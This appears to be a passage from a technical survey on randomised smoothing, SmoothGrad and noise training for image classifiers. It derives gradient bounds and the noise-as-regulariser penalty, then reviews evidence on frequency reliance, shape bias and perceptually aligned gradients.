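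∇p(x) = E[ε f(x + ε)] / σ²

*GREAT Score* (2023) gives this result under its usual name, Stein's lemma, and adds that the smoothed classifier is always differentiable, even if the base network has kinks or jumps or is a black box.

With hard votes, f is 1 on the copies that vote for the class and 0 on the rest, so the formula gives the average noise pattern of the copies that vote for the class, multiplied by p/σ². For example, if those copies tend to have a brighter pixel 7, brightening pixel 7 raises the vote share. When f is a continuous softmax output, the two formulas agree exactly.

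The two formulas behave differently with a finite number of copies. Salman and colleagues tried the second in their attack because it needs no gradients from the network and gives an unbiased estimate of ∇p, but the attack was quite weak. They suspected that the estimate varied too much from sample to sample. This variation is also the main obstacle to estimating a map from votes.

### Frequencies and the choice of σ

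Mehrpanah and colleagues generalise the sine example. A function can be written as a sum of waves, some of which go up and down slowly as a pixel gets brighter and some quickly. Take a wave sin(ωx), where ω is its frequency. Differentiation multiplies its size by ω, so fast waves dominate a plain gradient even when they contribute little to the score. They offer this as one reason why plain-gradient maps look scattered. Averaging over Gaussian noise multiplies the wave by exp(−ω²σ²/2), which removes the fast waves. SmoothGrad does both:

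ω exp(−ω²σ²/2)

This is small at very low and very high frequencies and largest at ω = 1/σ. It therefore acts as a band-pass filter, which lets through a middle band of frequencies.

These frequencies describe how the score changes as pixel values change. A classifier has high frequencies in Mehrpanah and colleagues' sense if its score rises and falls repeatedly while a single pixel goes from black to white. This differs from the usual meaning in image processing, where "high frequency" refers to fine spatial detail, such as the brickwork in a photograph of a wall. Similarly, SmoothGrad averages the gradient at each pixel over many noisy images and doesn't blur the map across neighbouring pixels. The two kinds of frequency may still be related, as Mehrpanah and colleagues report that fine spatial detail is more likely to be high-frequency for the model too.

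At σ = 0.1, the most favoured wave has a wavelength of 0.63 times the range from black to white. At σ = 0.5, its wavelength is more than three times that range, so the smoothed score follows close to a straight line or a gentle curve as any single pixel goes from black to white.

The filter can also remove patterns that depend slightly on each of many pixels. Suppose the score contains a wave sin(w·x) in which each of the 150,528 pixel values has a weight of 0.05. Changing a single pixel moves the wave through only a small part of its cycle. But w has length 19.4, so a perturbation of length 0.16 along w can take the wave from its lowest point to its highest while changing each pixel value by about a tenth of a brightness level. Averaging at σ = 0.5 multiplies the wave by exp(−47). Smoothing can therefore remove the kind of sensitivity that adversarial examples exploit, and its effect on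 the gradient.

Because σ decides which frequencies get through, changing it can reverse the order of two pixels. Suppose two pixels contribute waves of equal height with frequencies ω₁ < ω₂, both at their steepest point. With no noise, the faster pixel has the larger gradient. The slower pixel overtakes it once

σ² > 2 ln(ω₂/ω₁) / (ω₂² − ω₁²)

With frequencies of 10 and 50, the ranking changes at σ = 0.037. The network and the image are the same above and below this threshold, and each ranking is correct for the function smoothed with the σ used to produce it.

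Mehrpanah and colleagues state the reversal for squared gradients, but their proof fails in that case. It uses a formula in which high-frequency contributions fade as σ grows, whereas the averaged squared gradient of a sine wave settles at 12.5 in the table above. The formula multiplies two spectra where it should convolve them. The result holds for signed gradients. Their maps of an ImageNet ResNet-50 show that squared-gradient explanations change visibly with the settings, whatever the reason.

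They suggest either choosing σ by how well the filter matches the classifier's frequencies or averaging the squared maps over a range of σ. Both make sense for a standard network, where σ is only a setting of the explanation. A smoothed classifier leaves less choice, because the σ used for certification is part of the model and a map made with a different σ would explain a different model.

### Why confident predictions have small gradients

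The second formula also limits how large the gradient of a smoothed classifier can be. Let u be a direction of length 1, and let s = u·ε/σ be the amount of noise in that direction, measured in standard deviations. Then s follows a standard normal distribution, and the slope of p in the direction u is

u·∇p(x) = E[s f(x + ε)] / σ

The value of f is always between 0 and 1, and its average is p. To make the slope as large as possible, f should be 1 on the copies with the largest s and 0 on all the others. An average of p means that f is 1 exactly where s ≥ −Φ⁻¹(p). The average of s over that region, counting zero elsewhere, is φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), where φ is the standard normal density, the bell curve. No direction can have a steeper slope, so

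‖∇p(x)‖ ≤ φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) / σ

Salman and colleagues proved this for σ = 1, and rescaling the pixels gives the general case. The bound applies to averaged softmax probabilities and to vote shares, because both average a quantity between 0 and 1. It does not apply to averaged logits, which have no upper limit.

| Smoothed probability p | Largest possible gradient length at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.80 |
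| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 |

The certificate follows from the same bound, which implies that Φ⁻¹(p(x)) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. For p to fall from pA to one half, Φ⁻¹(p) has to fall from Φ⁻¹(pA) to zero, which takes a distance of at least σΦ⁻¹(pA), the certified radius. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) does the equivalent calculation by adding up the shortest distance needed for each small drop in probability. *GSmooth* (Hao, Ying and colleagues, 2022) extends that calculation from added noise to transformations such as blur.

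Real gradients may be far below this upper bound. A smoothed classifier reaches it only if its base classifier switches abruptly from 0 to 1 at a flat boundary. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) points out that a base network with a limited slope cannot switch that abruptly, so its smoothed version must have a smaller maximum gradient.

At p = 0.99, even a gradient at the ceiling is tiny for each pixel. If its length of 0.05 is spread evenly over 150,528 pixel values, the gradient for each value is about 0.00014. Changing one value from black to white would then change the probability by roughly 0.01 percentage points, if the slope stayed constant.

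None of this is visible in the usual picture, because most software rescales each map so that its largest values appear bright. An image with p = 0.5 and another with p = 0.99 can have gradients that differ in length by a factor of 15 or more and still produce equally bright maps. Rescaling also brightens sampling error. If the true gradient is very small and the number of copies is modest, much of the pattern in the map may come from the particular noise drawn. Printing the gradient's length and the value of p next to the map would at least show the reader how much the map was rescaled.

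## How training with noise changes what a classifier responds to

Training on noisy images changes a network's weights, which averaging at test time does not, so the network may come to rely on different parts of the image. The effect is easiest to work out for small noise, where noise training amounts to ordinary training plus a penalty on large input gradients.

### Small noise as a gradient penalty

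Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, derived the penalty. Take a network with one output f(x), trained to match a label y under squared error. Add noise ε with standard deviation σ to every input value and expand the output for small ε:

f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + ε·∇f(x) + ½ Σ_ij ε_i ε_j ∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j

Now subtract y, square, and average over the noise. Terms containing a single ε_i vanish because the noise has mean zero. The product ε_iε_j averages to σ² when i and j are the same input and to zero otherwise. Ignoring terms of order σ⁴ and above, this leaves

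E[(f(x + ε) − y)²] ≈ (f(x) − y)² + σ²‖∇f(x)‖² + σ²(f(x) − y)Δf(x)

where Δf is the sum of the second derivatives of f over all the inputs. The first term is the ordinary loss and the second penalises the squared length of the input gradient. The third is awkward, since it can be negative and has no lower limit.

Fortunately, the third term fades as the fit improves. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the best f(x) is the average label of inputs like x, apart from a correction of order σ². If 70% of the labels for some input are 1 and the rest are 0, then f is close to 0.7. The residual f − y is −0.3 in 70% of cases and 0.7 in the other 30%, which averages to zero. The third term is then of order σ⁴, even though no single residual is small. (Bishop's printed formula has an extra factor of one half on this term, apparently a slip, but it makes no difference once the term drops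 out.)

Image classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. With two classes, let z be the logit, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) the probability of class 1, and y either 1 or 0. The same expansion gives

E[loss(x + ε)] ≈ loss(x) + (σ²/2)[p(1 − p)‖∇z‖² + (p − y)Δz]

Again, the last term shrinks toward zero as p approaches the true class probability. Since ∇p = p(1 − p)∇z, the remaining penalty can also be written as (σ²/2)‖∇p‖²/(p(1 − p)), which is Bishop's form. With more than two classes and a softmax, p(1 − p)‖∇z‖² becomes the variance of ∂z_k/∂x_i across classes k, weighted by the class probabilities and summed over pixels i.

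The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so the same logit gradient adds about 25 times as much to the penalty when the network is uncertain about an image as when it is confident. A network can therefore lower the penalty by becoming more confident, without reducing its logit gradients. This works less well with larger noise, because steep logits then make the network confidently wrong on some noisy copies.

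### Where the expansion fails

Randomised smoothing uses noise far too large for this expansion. At σ = 0.5, noise moves a 224 × 224 colour image a distance of about 194, and derivatives at the clean image may give no information about how the network behaves that far away.

The sine term in the earlier worked example, 0.1 sin(50x₂), shows how wrong the expansion can be. At x₂ = 0 its slope is 5. If the label there is 0, the expansion predicts that noise of σ = 0.5 will raise the squared error by 0.25 × 25 = 6.25. But the sine term stays between −0.1 and 0.1, so the squared error can't exceed 0.01, and it averages 0.005 under the noise.

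There is an exact version for any σ. Write f̄(x) for the average of f over the noise, which is the smoothed output. The usual split of a squared error into bias and variance then gives

E[(f(x + ε) − y)²] = (f̄(x) − y)² + Var f(x + ε)

So noise training rewards a smoothed output that matches the label and penalises noisy copies that disagree with each other. The variance also limits the smoothed gradient. By the earlier formula, the slope of f̄ in any direction is E[s f(x + ε)]/σ. The standardised noise s has mean 0 and variance 1, so the expectation is a covariance and can't exceed the standard deviation of f. Hence

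Var f(x + ε) ≥ σ²‖∇f̄(x)‖²

A penalty like Bishop's therefore applies at any noise level, but it acts on the gradient of the smoothed output. Training with noise constrains the network's own gradient less. A small, fast ripple like the sine term adds at most 0.01 to the loss, however steep it is, so a noise-trained network can still have a jagged gradient at a particular image.

Given a noisy input, a perfectly trained network would return the average label of the clean inputs that could have produced it. Reed, Marks and Oh (1992), in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input Data*, describe the effective target as the actual target convolved with the noise density, meaning averaged over nearby inputs. Strictly, the average also gives more weight to inputs that occur more often. Their description doesn't require the noise to be small. They also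 note that, in practice, the network needs many more training presentations to average out the noise.

### An example with two features

A classifier with two inputs shows how training with large noise changes the evidence a model uses. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature is x₁ = y + noise of standard deviation 1, and the second is x₂ = 0.1y + independent noise of standard deviation 0.05. A classifier using only x₁ is 84.1% accurate, while one using only x₂ is 97.7% accurate, because the signal in x₂ is ten times smaller but the noise is twenty times smaller.

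The best classifier for independent Gaussian features weights each one by its signal divided by its variance. The weights are 1/1² = 1 for x₁ and 0.1/0.05² = 40 for x₂. The log-odds of y = +1 are 2x₁ + 80x₂, and the classifier is 98.7% accurate.

Noise training adds σ² to both variances, so the best weights become

w₁ = 1/(1 + σ²) and w₂ = 0.1/(0.0025 + σ²)

The extra variance hardly matters to x₁, which was already noisy. For x₂ at σ = 0.5, it multiplies the variance by 101.

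| σ in training | Weight on x₁ | Weight on x₂ | Accuracy on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 40.0 | 98.7% |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 20.0 | 98.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 8.0 | 95.3% |
| 0.25 | 0.94 | 1.54 | 87.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 85.3% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 84.6% |

The two weights are equal at σ = 0.33. By σ = 0.5, the classifier is barely more accurate on clean data than one that ignores x₂. On data with that much noise, it is 82.0% accurate, compared with 59.8% for the clean classifier. It is also harder to fool, since the centre of each class lies 0.94 from its decision boundary, compared with 0.125 for the clean classifier.

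These results don't rely on a small-noise expansion. If we instead fit a linear function by squared error, its second derivatives are zero, so the gradient penalty is exactly σ²(w₁² + w₂²) at every σ, and the ratio of the weights is the same.

The clean classifier's log-odds have the gradient (2, 80) everywhere, so SmoothGrad also gives (2, 80), at any σ and with any number of noisy copies. The extra terms in Seo and colleagues' series all involve higher derivatives, which are zero here. Averaging the classifier's probabilities or votes would shorten the gradient but leave the ratio of its components at 1 to 40, because both depend on the input only through x₁ + 40x₂. The noise-trained classifier's log-odds have the gradient (1.6, 0.79), in which the first component is about twice the second.

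The noise-trained model's map therefore differs from the clean classifier's because the two models use different evidence. No amount of averaging would turn the clean classifier's map into the noise-trained one. It would also be a mistake to use the noise-trained map to explain the clean classifier, which gets most of its accuracy from x₂. Real image networks are nonlinear, so averaging at test time can change their maps too, as it did in the sine example.

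### Fine detail and coarse structure in photographs

In photographs, fine detail is a plausible counterpart of x₂. Fine detail has high spatial frequency, which is different from the frequency in the band-pass account. Gaussian noise has the same power at every spatial frequency, while photographs have most of their power at low ones. As the noise increases, it therefore obscures fine detail long before it obscures coarse structure.

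Fine detail contains information that a classifier can use. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested ImageNet networks on heavily filtered images. One network classified more than 50% of images correctly from their high frequencies alone, although people could see almost nothing in them. Another classified more than 30% correctly when the images were reduced to blobs of colour.

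Their main experiment compared standard and noise-trained networks, using a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They drew the noise level for each batch at random, from zero up to 0.1 on CIFAR-10 or 0.4 on ImageNet. Training therefore included nearly clean images, whereas Cohen and colleagues trained their base networks at one fixed σ.

Yin and colleagues then added one wave pattern at a time to the test images, each with the same ℓ2 length, and recorded the error for each spatial frequency. The standard networks were highly sensitive to everything except the lowest frequencies. Noise training made the networks far more robust to high frequencies but somewhat less robust to the very lowest. A second test on CIFAR-10 used random noise restricted to a band of frequencies. The standard network made less than half as many errors as the noise-trained one when the noise was confined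 to a narrow low-frequency band, but the noise-trained network did far better with high-frequency noise.

Everyday image corruptions show a similar pattern. The figures below are accuracies averaged over five levels of severity.

| Test images | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, noise-trained | ImageNet, standard | ImageNet, noise-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 76.2% | 74.3% |
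| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 42.9% | 68.2% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 41.9% | 52.2% |
| JPEG compression | 80.1% | 90.8% | 66.3% | 70.0% |
| Defocus blur | 84.6% | 83.7% | 50.2% | 52.9% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 57.2% | 47.4% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 44.5% | 35.8% |

Fog and contrast changes mostly affect low frequencies, and they are the corruptions in the table on which noise training hurts performance most. When the coarse structure of an image changes, a network that has stopped using fine detail has less other information to classify it with.

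The frequency account doesn't explain everything, though. Yin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on random noise with the same frequency content as fog. Its accuracy on the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%, when it should have risen if frequency were all that mattered. They suspect that low frequencies are harder for a network to learn to ignore than high ones, because photographs contain so much low-frequency information.

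Noise training evidently does more than remove high frequencies. On images with Gaussian noise, an ImageNet network with a low-pass filter on its input scored 49.0%, compared with 44.9% for the standard network and 69.6% for the noise-trained one. A different cutoff might have done better, but this filter already reduced accuracy on clean images to 70.8%. Noise training probably also teaches the network to combine weak evidence from many pixels, which helps because independent noise partly cancels in a sum.

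Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, began with networks trained to match recordings from the human visual cortex, which makes them harder to attack. They measured which frequencies each network relied on by taking the spectrum of the adversarial perturbations that fooled it. Since the attacks follow input gradients, this is close to measuring the spectrum of the gradients themselves. The more robust networks had a smaller share of their perturbation power in a high band, from 56 to 112 cycles per image (rank correlation with robustness −0.81), and a larger share below 3.5 cycles per image (0.87) and in a middle band from 28 to 56 (0.98).

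Shao and colleagues then tried to produce the robustness directly by replacing 30% or 50% of the training images with versions scrambled outside a chosen frequency band. Steering networks towards the middle band didn't improve robustness and sometimes reduced it, despite the correlation of 0.98. Steering them towards low frequencies helped only modestly, although it changed their frequency reliance much more than matching the brain recordings had. The result doesn't carry over directly to Gaussian noise, but it does make it risky to treat a coarser-looking gradient as the reason a network is robust.

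### Texture and shape

Fine detail is often texture, so we might expect noise training to make a network rely more on shape. The usual test uses images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, and counts how often the network predicts each class. On this test, standard ImageNet networks seemed to rely more on texture.

Recent work has cast doubt on both the test and that conclusion. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) points out that such images show which cue a network follows when the two disagree, not how much it relies on either in an ordinary photograph. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds that the usual score is a ratio, so a network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same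 score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. Many of the images are also hard to read, and people identified the texture in only 42% of them.

Kim and colleagues built a replacement test with separate shape and texture images and used it on 32 versions of ResNet-50 trained in different ways. The standard network's texture preference was 0.77 on the old test and 0.49 on the new one, which is almost no preference. They note that this result agrees with *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), which tested networks by degrading one cue at a time.

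Five of the 32 networks were trained on images with distorted texture. As a group, they showed a significantly stronger shape bias than the standard network on both the old test (p = 0.003) and the new one (p = 0.010). This is the closest recent evidence on noise training, but it is only loosely related because the five networks were trained with methods such as AugMix and PixMix, which mix several kinds of distortion. Two other recent benchmarks that Kim and colleagues ran showed no significant change in the same networks.

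The evidence on adversarial training, which also penalises input gradients, is even less settled. The old test showed a large shift towards shape in 12 adversarially trained networks (p = 0.00005). The new test showed no shift (p = 0.49) and no increase in sensitivity to either cue. Kim and colleagues treat this as support for their benchmark, because they had expected adversarial training to affect neither preference. But a benchmark chosen partly because it gives the expected answer can't be strong evidence for that answer.

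There is good evidence that noise training reduces a network's reliance on high spatial frequencies, but much weaker evidence that it makes the network rely on shape. A network that loses fine texture could use colour or coarse texture instead of outlines, and any of these would satisfy the penalty on the gradient.

### Stronger training for smoothing

Plain noise training optimises the base network only to label noisy images correctly. Other methods optimise it more directly for the smoothed classifier's vote, and most of them strengthen the gradient penalty in some way.

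Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, add a term that penalises disagreement among noisy copies of the same image. It is λ times the cross-entropy between each copy's prediction and the mean prediction. That cross-entropy is the sum of two parts:

- the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far each prediction is from the mean;
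- the entropy of the mean prediction, which is large when the mean is undecided.

With two classes and small noise, the divergence averages to about (σ²/2)‖∇p‖²/(p(1 − p)), which is the same as Bishop's penalty. The extra term therefore multiplies the gradient penalty by about 1 + λ, and Jeong and Shin used λ = 10 or 20 in most of their main tests. This factor is only a rough guide at their noise levels, especially because they estimated the mean from two copies. The entropy part keeps the network from lowering the divergence by giving every class the same probability, which Jeong and Shin often saw when they used the divergence alone with a large λ.

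Stability training, an older method, trains the network to predict the label from the clean image and penalises any difference between its predictions on the clean and noisy images. In Jeong and Shin's tests, it did no better than plain noise training. They suggest that making the network perform well on both clean and noisy images is harder than necessary, since the smoothed classifier runs it only on noisy ones.

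Adversarial training of the smoothed classifier, from *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, works on the smoothed gradient instead. For each training image, the program searches within a distance r for the point where the smoothed classifier's loss, −log f̄, is highest. It then trains the base network on noisy copies of that point. Over a short distance, the worst step raises the loss by about

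r‖∇f̄(x)‖ / f̄(x)

so the method adds roughly this much to the noise-training loss. The penalty grows with the length of the gradient, not its square, so it still presses on gradients that are already small. Attacking the base network alone isn't enough. Salman and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial training gave noticeably lower certified accuracy, because the resulting network wasn't suited to noisy inputs.

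MACER trains a classifier by maximising a differentiable approximation of the certified radius, which raises the smoothed probability of the correct class. The largest possible smoothed gradient shrinks as that probability approaches 1, so MACER also limits the gradient without an explicit gradient term.

Jeong and Shin compared these methods on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5. The average radius in the table counts misclassified images as zero.

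| Training method | Average certified radius | Accuracy at radius 0 | Accuracy at radius 1.0 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 0.525 | 65.7% | 22.0% | 4.6 hours |
| Stability training | 0.521 | 60.6% | 23.9% | not given |
| MACER | 0.691 | 64.2% | 34.8% | 14.1 hours |
| Adversarial training of the smoothed classifier | 0.717 | 53.1% | 37.2% | 23.1 hours |
| Noise and consistency, λ = 20 | 0.737 | 59.0% | 37.8% | 8.7 hours |

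On ImageNet at the same σ, the differences were smaller. Certified accuracy at radius 1.0 was 37% with noise only, 41% with consistency and 43% with adversarial training of the smoothed classifier.

All the networks in the table used the same σ for training and voting, but they may respond to different features. In the two-feature example with squared error, penalising the variance across noisy copies with weight λ has exactly the same effect as multiplying σ² by 1 + λ. At σ = 0.1, plain noise training weights x₂ eight times as heavily as x₁. With λ = 10 at the same σ, the two weights are almost equal. Anyone comparing maps from two certified models therefore needs to know how each base network was trained as well as its σ.

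## What the maps of noise-trained and smoothed models look like

Maps from noise-trained and smoothed models often look more like the object in the picture than maps from standard networks do. The usual name for this is "perceptually aligned gradients", but researchers have used the name for several different findings. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) distinguish three:

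- A single input gradient of a robust model highlights features that people recognise, and mostly ignores distracting parts of the image.
- Repeated small steps along the gradient of a chosen class turn an image into something that resembles that class.
- SmoothGrad maps look sharper than the plain gradients of standard networks.

Evidence for one of these findings doesn't establish the others. A linear classifier has the same gradient at every image, so taking 300 steps adds the same map to the image 300 times. A neural network's gradient changes as the image changes, so many steps may build up an object that no single gradient shows. SmoothGrad works on any network with gradients, so a sharp SmoothGrad map doesn't require a robust network.

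### Noise in training and noise at explanation time

Smilkov and colleagues tested noise in training and noise at explanation time, separately and together. They used a small convolutional network for MNIST (handwritten digits) and the larger Inception v3 for ImageNet. For each network, they compared plain-gradient and SmoothGrad maps from versions trained with and without noise. The third column of the table follows from the fact that the average of the gradients equals the gradient of the average score.

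| Training images | Map | Model whose gradient the map shows | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Plain gradient | Standard network | Grainiest |
| Clean | SmoothGrad | Standard network, smoothed | Cleaner |
| Noisy | Plain gradient | Noise-trained network | Cleaner |
| Noisy | SmoothGrad | Noise-trained network, smoothed | Most coherent |

The SmoothGrad paper doesn't state how much noise was used in training. For SmoothGrad itself, it favours noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range, though the best level varied from image to image. It averages gradients over 50 noisy copies of each image for Inception and 100 for MNIST.

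Smilkov and colleagues describe the effects of noise training and SmoothGrad as seemingly additive, though they judged this by eye. This is plausible because a noise-trained network's score can still have small, rapid fluctuations, which SmoothGrad averages out.

"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" reports that, on inspection of a random sample of 200 images, SmoothGrad on its own gave consistently more coherent maps than plain gradients or Integrated Gradients. The improvement was largest when the object stood against a uniform background. For images containing two objects, such as a cat and a dog, the paper also subtracts the map for one class from the map for the other. In this test, SmoothGrad separated the two objects better than the other methods.

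"Coherent" here means that the highlights fall on the object, not the background. This criterion favours maps that match what people expect. If a network recognised gazelles partly by the grass around them, an accurate map would highlight the grass and look less coherent.

### Noise training without averaging

Srinivas and colleagues measured how noise training changes plain gradients, using ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 at a range of noise levels. They call this training "randomized smoothing", but they computed each gradient on a single network, without averaging over noisy copies of the input, so any change comes from training.

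As a standard of comparison they used the score of the image distribution, which is the gradient of the log density of images and points towards more probable images. A diffusion model can estimate it. If D(x, s) is the model's denoised version of an image x at noise level s, the estimated score is

(D(x, s) − x) / s²

They then used LPIPS to measure how similar each network's gradient looked to this score. LPIPS passes two images through a separate network and compares the internal activations they produce. It agrees well with people's judgements of how similar two images look.

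As the training noise increased, the similarity between the gradients and the score rose to a peak and then fell. Accuracy fell steeply at high noise levels. Networks trained with a gradient penalty or with adversarial training showed the same rise and fall in similarity. The plots cover ten random seeds, so the pattern doesn't depend on a single training run.

The main CIFAR-10 test used the sum of the gradients of all ten logits, which is not how one would explain a single prediction. Repeating the comparison with the gradient of the predicted class and a class-conditional diffusion model gave the same pattern.

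This is the best available evidence that noise training alone makes plain gradients look different, although similarity to the score is only a stand-in for what people see. LPIPS was designed for ordinary images, and gradient maps are unusual. Srinivas and colleagues' example gradients support the measurement, since those near the peak look like the score and those from networks with very little or very strong regularisation do not.

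### Drawing a class with repeated gradient steps

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) introduced the name "perceptually aligned gradients" for images made by repeated gradient steps. Santurkar and colleagues had already shown that such steps could produce recognisable objects when applied with adversarially trained networks. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur and colleagues asked whether the same was true of smoothed classifiers.

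Their main smoothed classifier had a ResNet-50 base network, trained on ImageNet with Gaussian noise, and σ = 0.5. They started from a photograph x₀, picked a target class t at random, and looked for an image x that solved

maximise E[z_t(x + ε)] subject to ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ 40

where z_t is the base network's logit for the target class. At each step, they drew 20 noise vectors, averaged the gradients of z_t over the 20 noisy copies, and moved the image along the average. If the image ended up more than 40 from the original in ℓ2 distance, they moved it back to that distance. They took 300 steps.

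A change of length 40 is much larger than an ordinary adversarial perturbation. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, it changes each pixel value by about 26 brightness levels out of 255. It is also about 20 times the largest radius that randomised smoothing can certify with 100,000 noisy copies at σ = 0.5. A robust classifier should still change its label when an image changes enough, and the experiment shows what the image looks like at that point.

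The changed images were grainy versions of the original photograph for the standard network, but visibly resembled the target class for the smoothed classifier and an adversarially trained network.

Kaur and colleagues also generated images from blurry seed images instead of photographs. They fitted a multivariate Gaussian distribution to the images of a class, drew a seed from it, and followed the gradient from there. The results looked like members of the class but often weren't coherent as a whole. One image of a solar dish, for example, contained several overlapping dishes.

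The noise level affected the composition of the images. With σ = 1.0, the steps tended to produce a single coherent object, while with σ = 0.25 they scattered features of the class around the picture. This does not necessarily conflict with Srinivas and colleagues' finding that too much noise makes gradients less aligned. The two experiments used different datasets and looked at different things, and three noise levels may not be enough to reach a peak.

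These experiments don't separate the effect of training with noise from the effect of averaging at test time, because they compare a smoothed classifier that had both with a standard network that had neither. The comparison of noise levels has the same problem if each base network was trained at the σ used for smoothing, as is usual. To separate the two effects, we would need to repeat the procedure with averaged gradients from a standard network and with plain gradients from a noise-trained one.

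Kaur and colleagues came closest to such a test by comparing 1, 5, 20, 25, 50 and 75 noisy copies per step. They saw little difference from 20 upwards. Images made with a single copy looked only a bit less developed, and a terrier had fewer ears than with larger samples. Each step uses fresh noise, however, so 300 steps with one copy each still combine gradients from 300 noisy images. The small differences therefore don't show that averaging is unimportant. A single SmoothGrad map has no later steps to average out its sampling error, so it may need far more copies than one step of this procedure.

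The choice of objective matters more for what we can learn from the pictures about a certified model. Kaur and colleagues maximised the averaged logit, which the certificate does not cover. They also tried minimising the cross-entropy of the smoothed classifier, −log p_t, where p_t is the averaged softmax probability of the target class. This objective is closer to the certified quantity, and its steps follow the smoothed classifier's own gradient, apart from sampling error. However, the resulting images looked less like the target class, so they used averaged logits for most of the paper.

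The difference may partly come from sampling. With N noisy copies and probabilities f_1, …, f_N for the target class, the gradient of the estimated log probability is

Σ_i w_i ∇log f_i, with w_i = f_i / Σ_j f_j

A copy with a higher target probability therefore gets more weight. If the target class has a probability of 1% on one copy and 0.01% on the other 19, the first copy gets 84% of the weight, and the step is close to the gradient at a single noisy image. Averaging the logits gives all 20 copies equal weight. More samples might narrow the gap in quality, but the comparison doesn't show whether they would, because it used the same σ and a different step size for each objective.

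Kaur and colleagues compared base networks trained with plain noise to ones trained by adversarial training of the smoothed classifier, at σ = 0.5 and 1.0, and found no large difference in image quality. This supports their main claim that recognisable images don't depend on adversarial training. But they judged all these images by eye, without independent raters or a numerical measure, so they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

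### Comparisons with adversarial training

In *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024) compared noise training with adversarial training to find out whether adversarial training cleans up maps simply because it perturbs the training images. They trained EfficientNet-B0 networks on ImageNette, a subset of ImageNet with ten easily distinguished classes, and drew plain-gradient maps. Noise training gave cleaner maps than standard training, but its maps looked much worse than those from adversarial training.

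Gong and colleagues don't give the noise level, σ, which weakens the comparison. If gradients look best at an intermediate σ, as Srinivas and colleagues found on CIFAR-10, a poor choice of σ could explain some of the gap.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect different maps. A common form of adversarial training lets the attack change every pixel value by up to ε. For small ε, the most damaging attack is the fast gradient sign step, which raises the loss L by about

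ε Σ_i |∂L/∂x_i|

Adversarial training therefore penalises the sum of the absolute gradients, while small-noise training penalises the sum of their squares. For example, the squares of the four-pixel gradients (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) both add up to 1, so the noise penalty treats them equally. Their absolute values add up to 1 and 2, so adversarial training favours the gradient concentrated on one pixel. This gives sparser maps, in which a few pixels stand out and the rest are nearly black.

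However, the penalty can't be the whole explanation. Gong and colleagues trained networks with a penalty applied directly to the input gradients, and the maps had no clear structure, which they attribute to the difficulty of optimising such a penalty. Srinivas and colleagues got aligned gradients from a direct penalty, but they penalised the squared length of the gradient and used a different dataset.

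Most numerical comparisons cover only adversarially trained networks. They often use the Gini index, which is 0 if every pixel has the same value and approaches 1 if a few pixels hold almost all of the total. The absolute values of pure Gaussian noise have a Gini index of about 0.41. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) found much sparser Integrated Gradients maps after adversarial training, both by eye and by this index. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) report the index for both plain gradients and Integrated Gradients in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, which is mainly about the stability of maps. Their figures and those of Gong and colleagues are below.

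| Gini index of maps | Standard | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, plain gradient | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Integrated Gradients | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10, plain gradient | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| ImageNette, plain gradient | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| ImageNette, Integrated Gradients | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| ImageNette, plain gradient (Gong and colleagues) | 0.47 | 0.57 to 0.66 |

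The range in the last row covers three strengths of adversarial training. The weakest gave 0.57 with no loss of accuracy, and the strongest gave 0.66 but cut accuracy from 89.0% to 78.9%. In Bhusal and colleagues' ImageNette test, the plain-gradient index rose by only 0.02, although accuracy fell from 96.3% to 70.8%. The two groups used different architectures and attacks, so the effect on sparsity evidently depends on the details of training.

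A high Gini index doesn't mean that a map looks like an object, since a few bright dots in random places would also score close to 1. The image itself can raise the index too. Bhusal and colleagues computed Integrated Gradients from a baseline of zero, and Fashion-MNIST shows clothes on a black background, so the background pixels probably have an attribution of exactly zero for any network. That would help explain why the standard network already reaches 0.77 on Fashion-MNIST. Smilkov and colleagues point out that multiplying a gradient by pixel values can also copy edges from the photograph into the map, even where the gradient has no edge.

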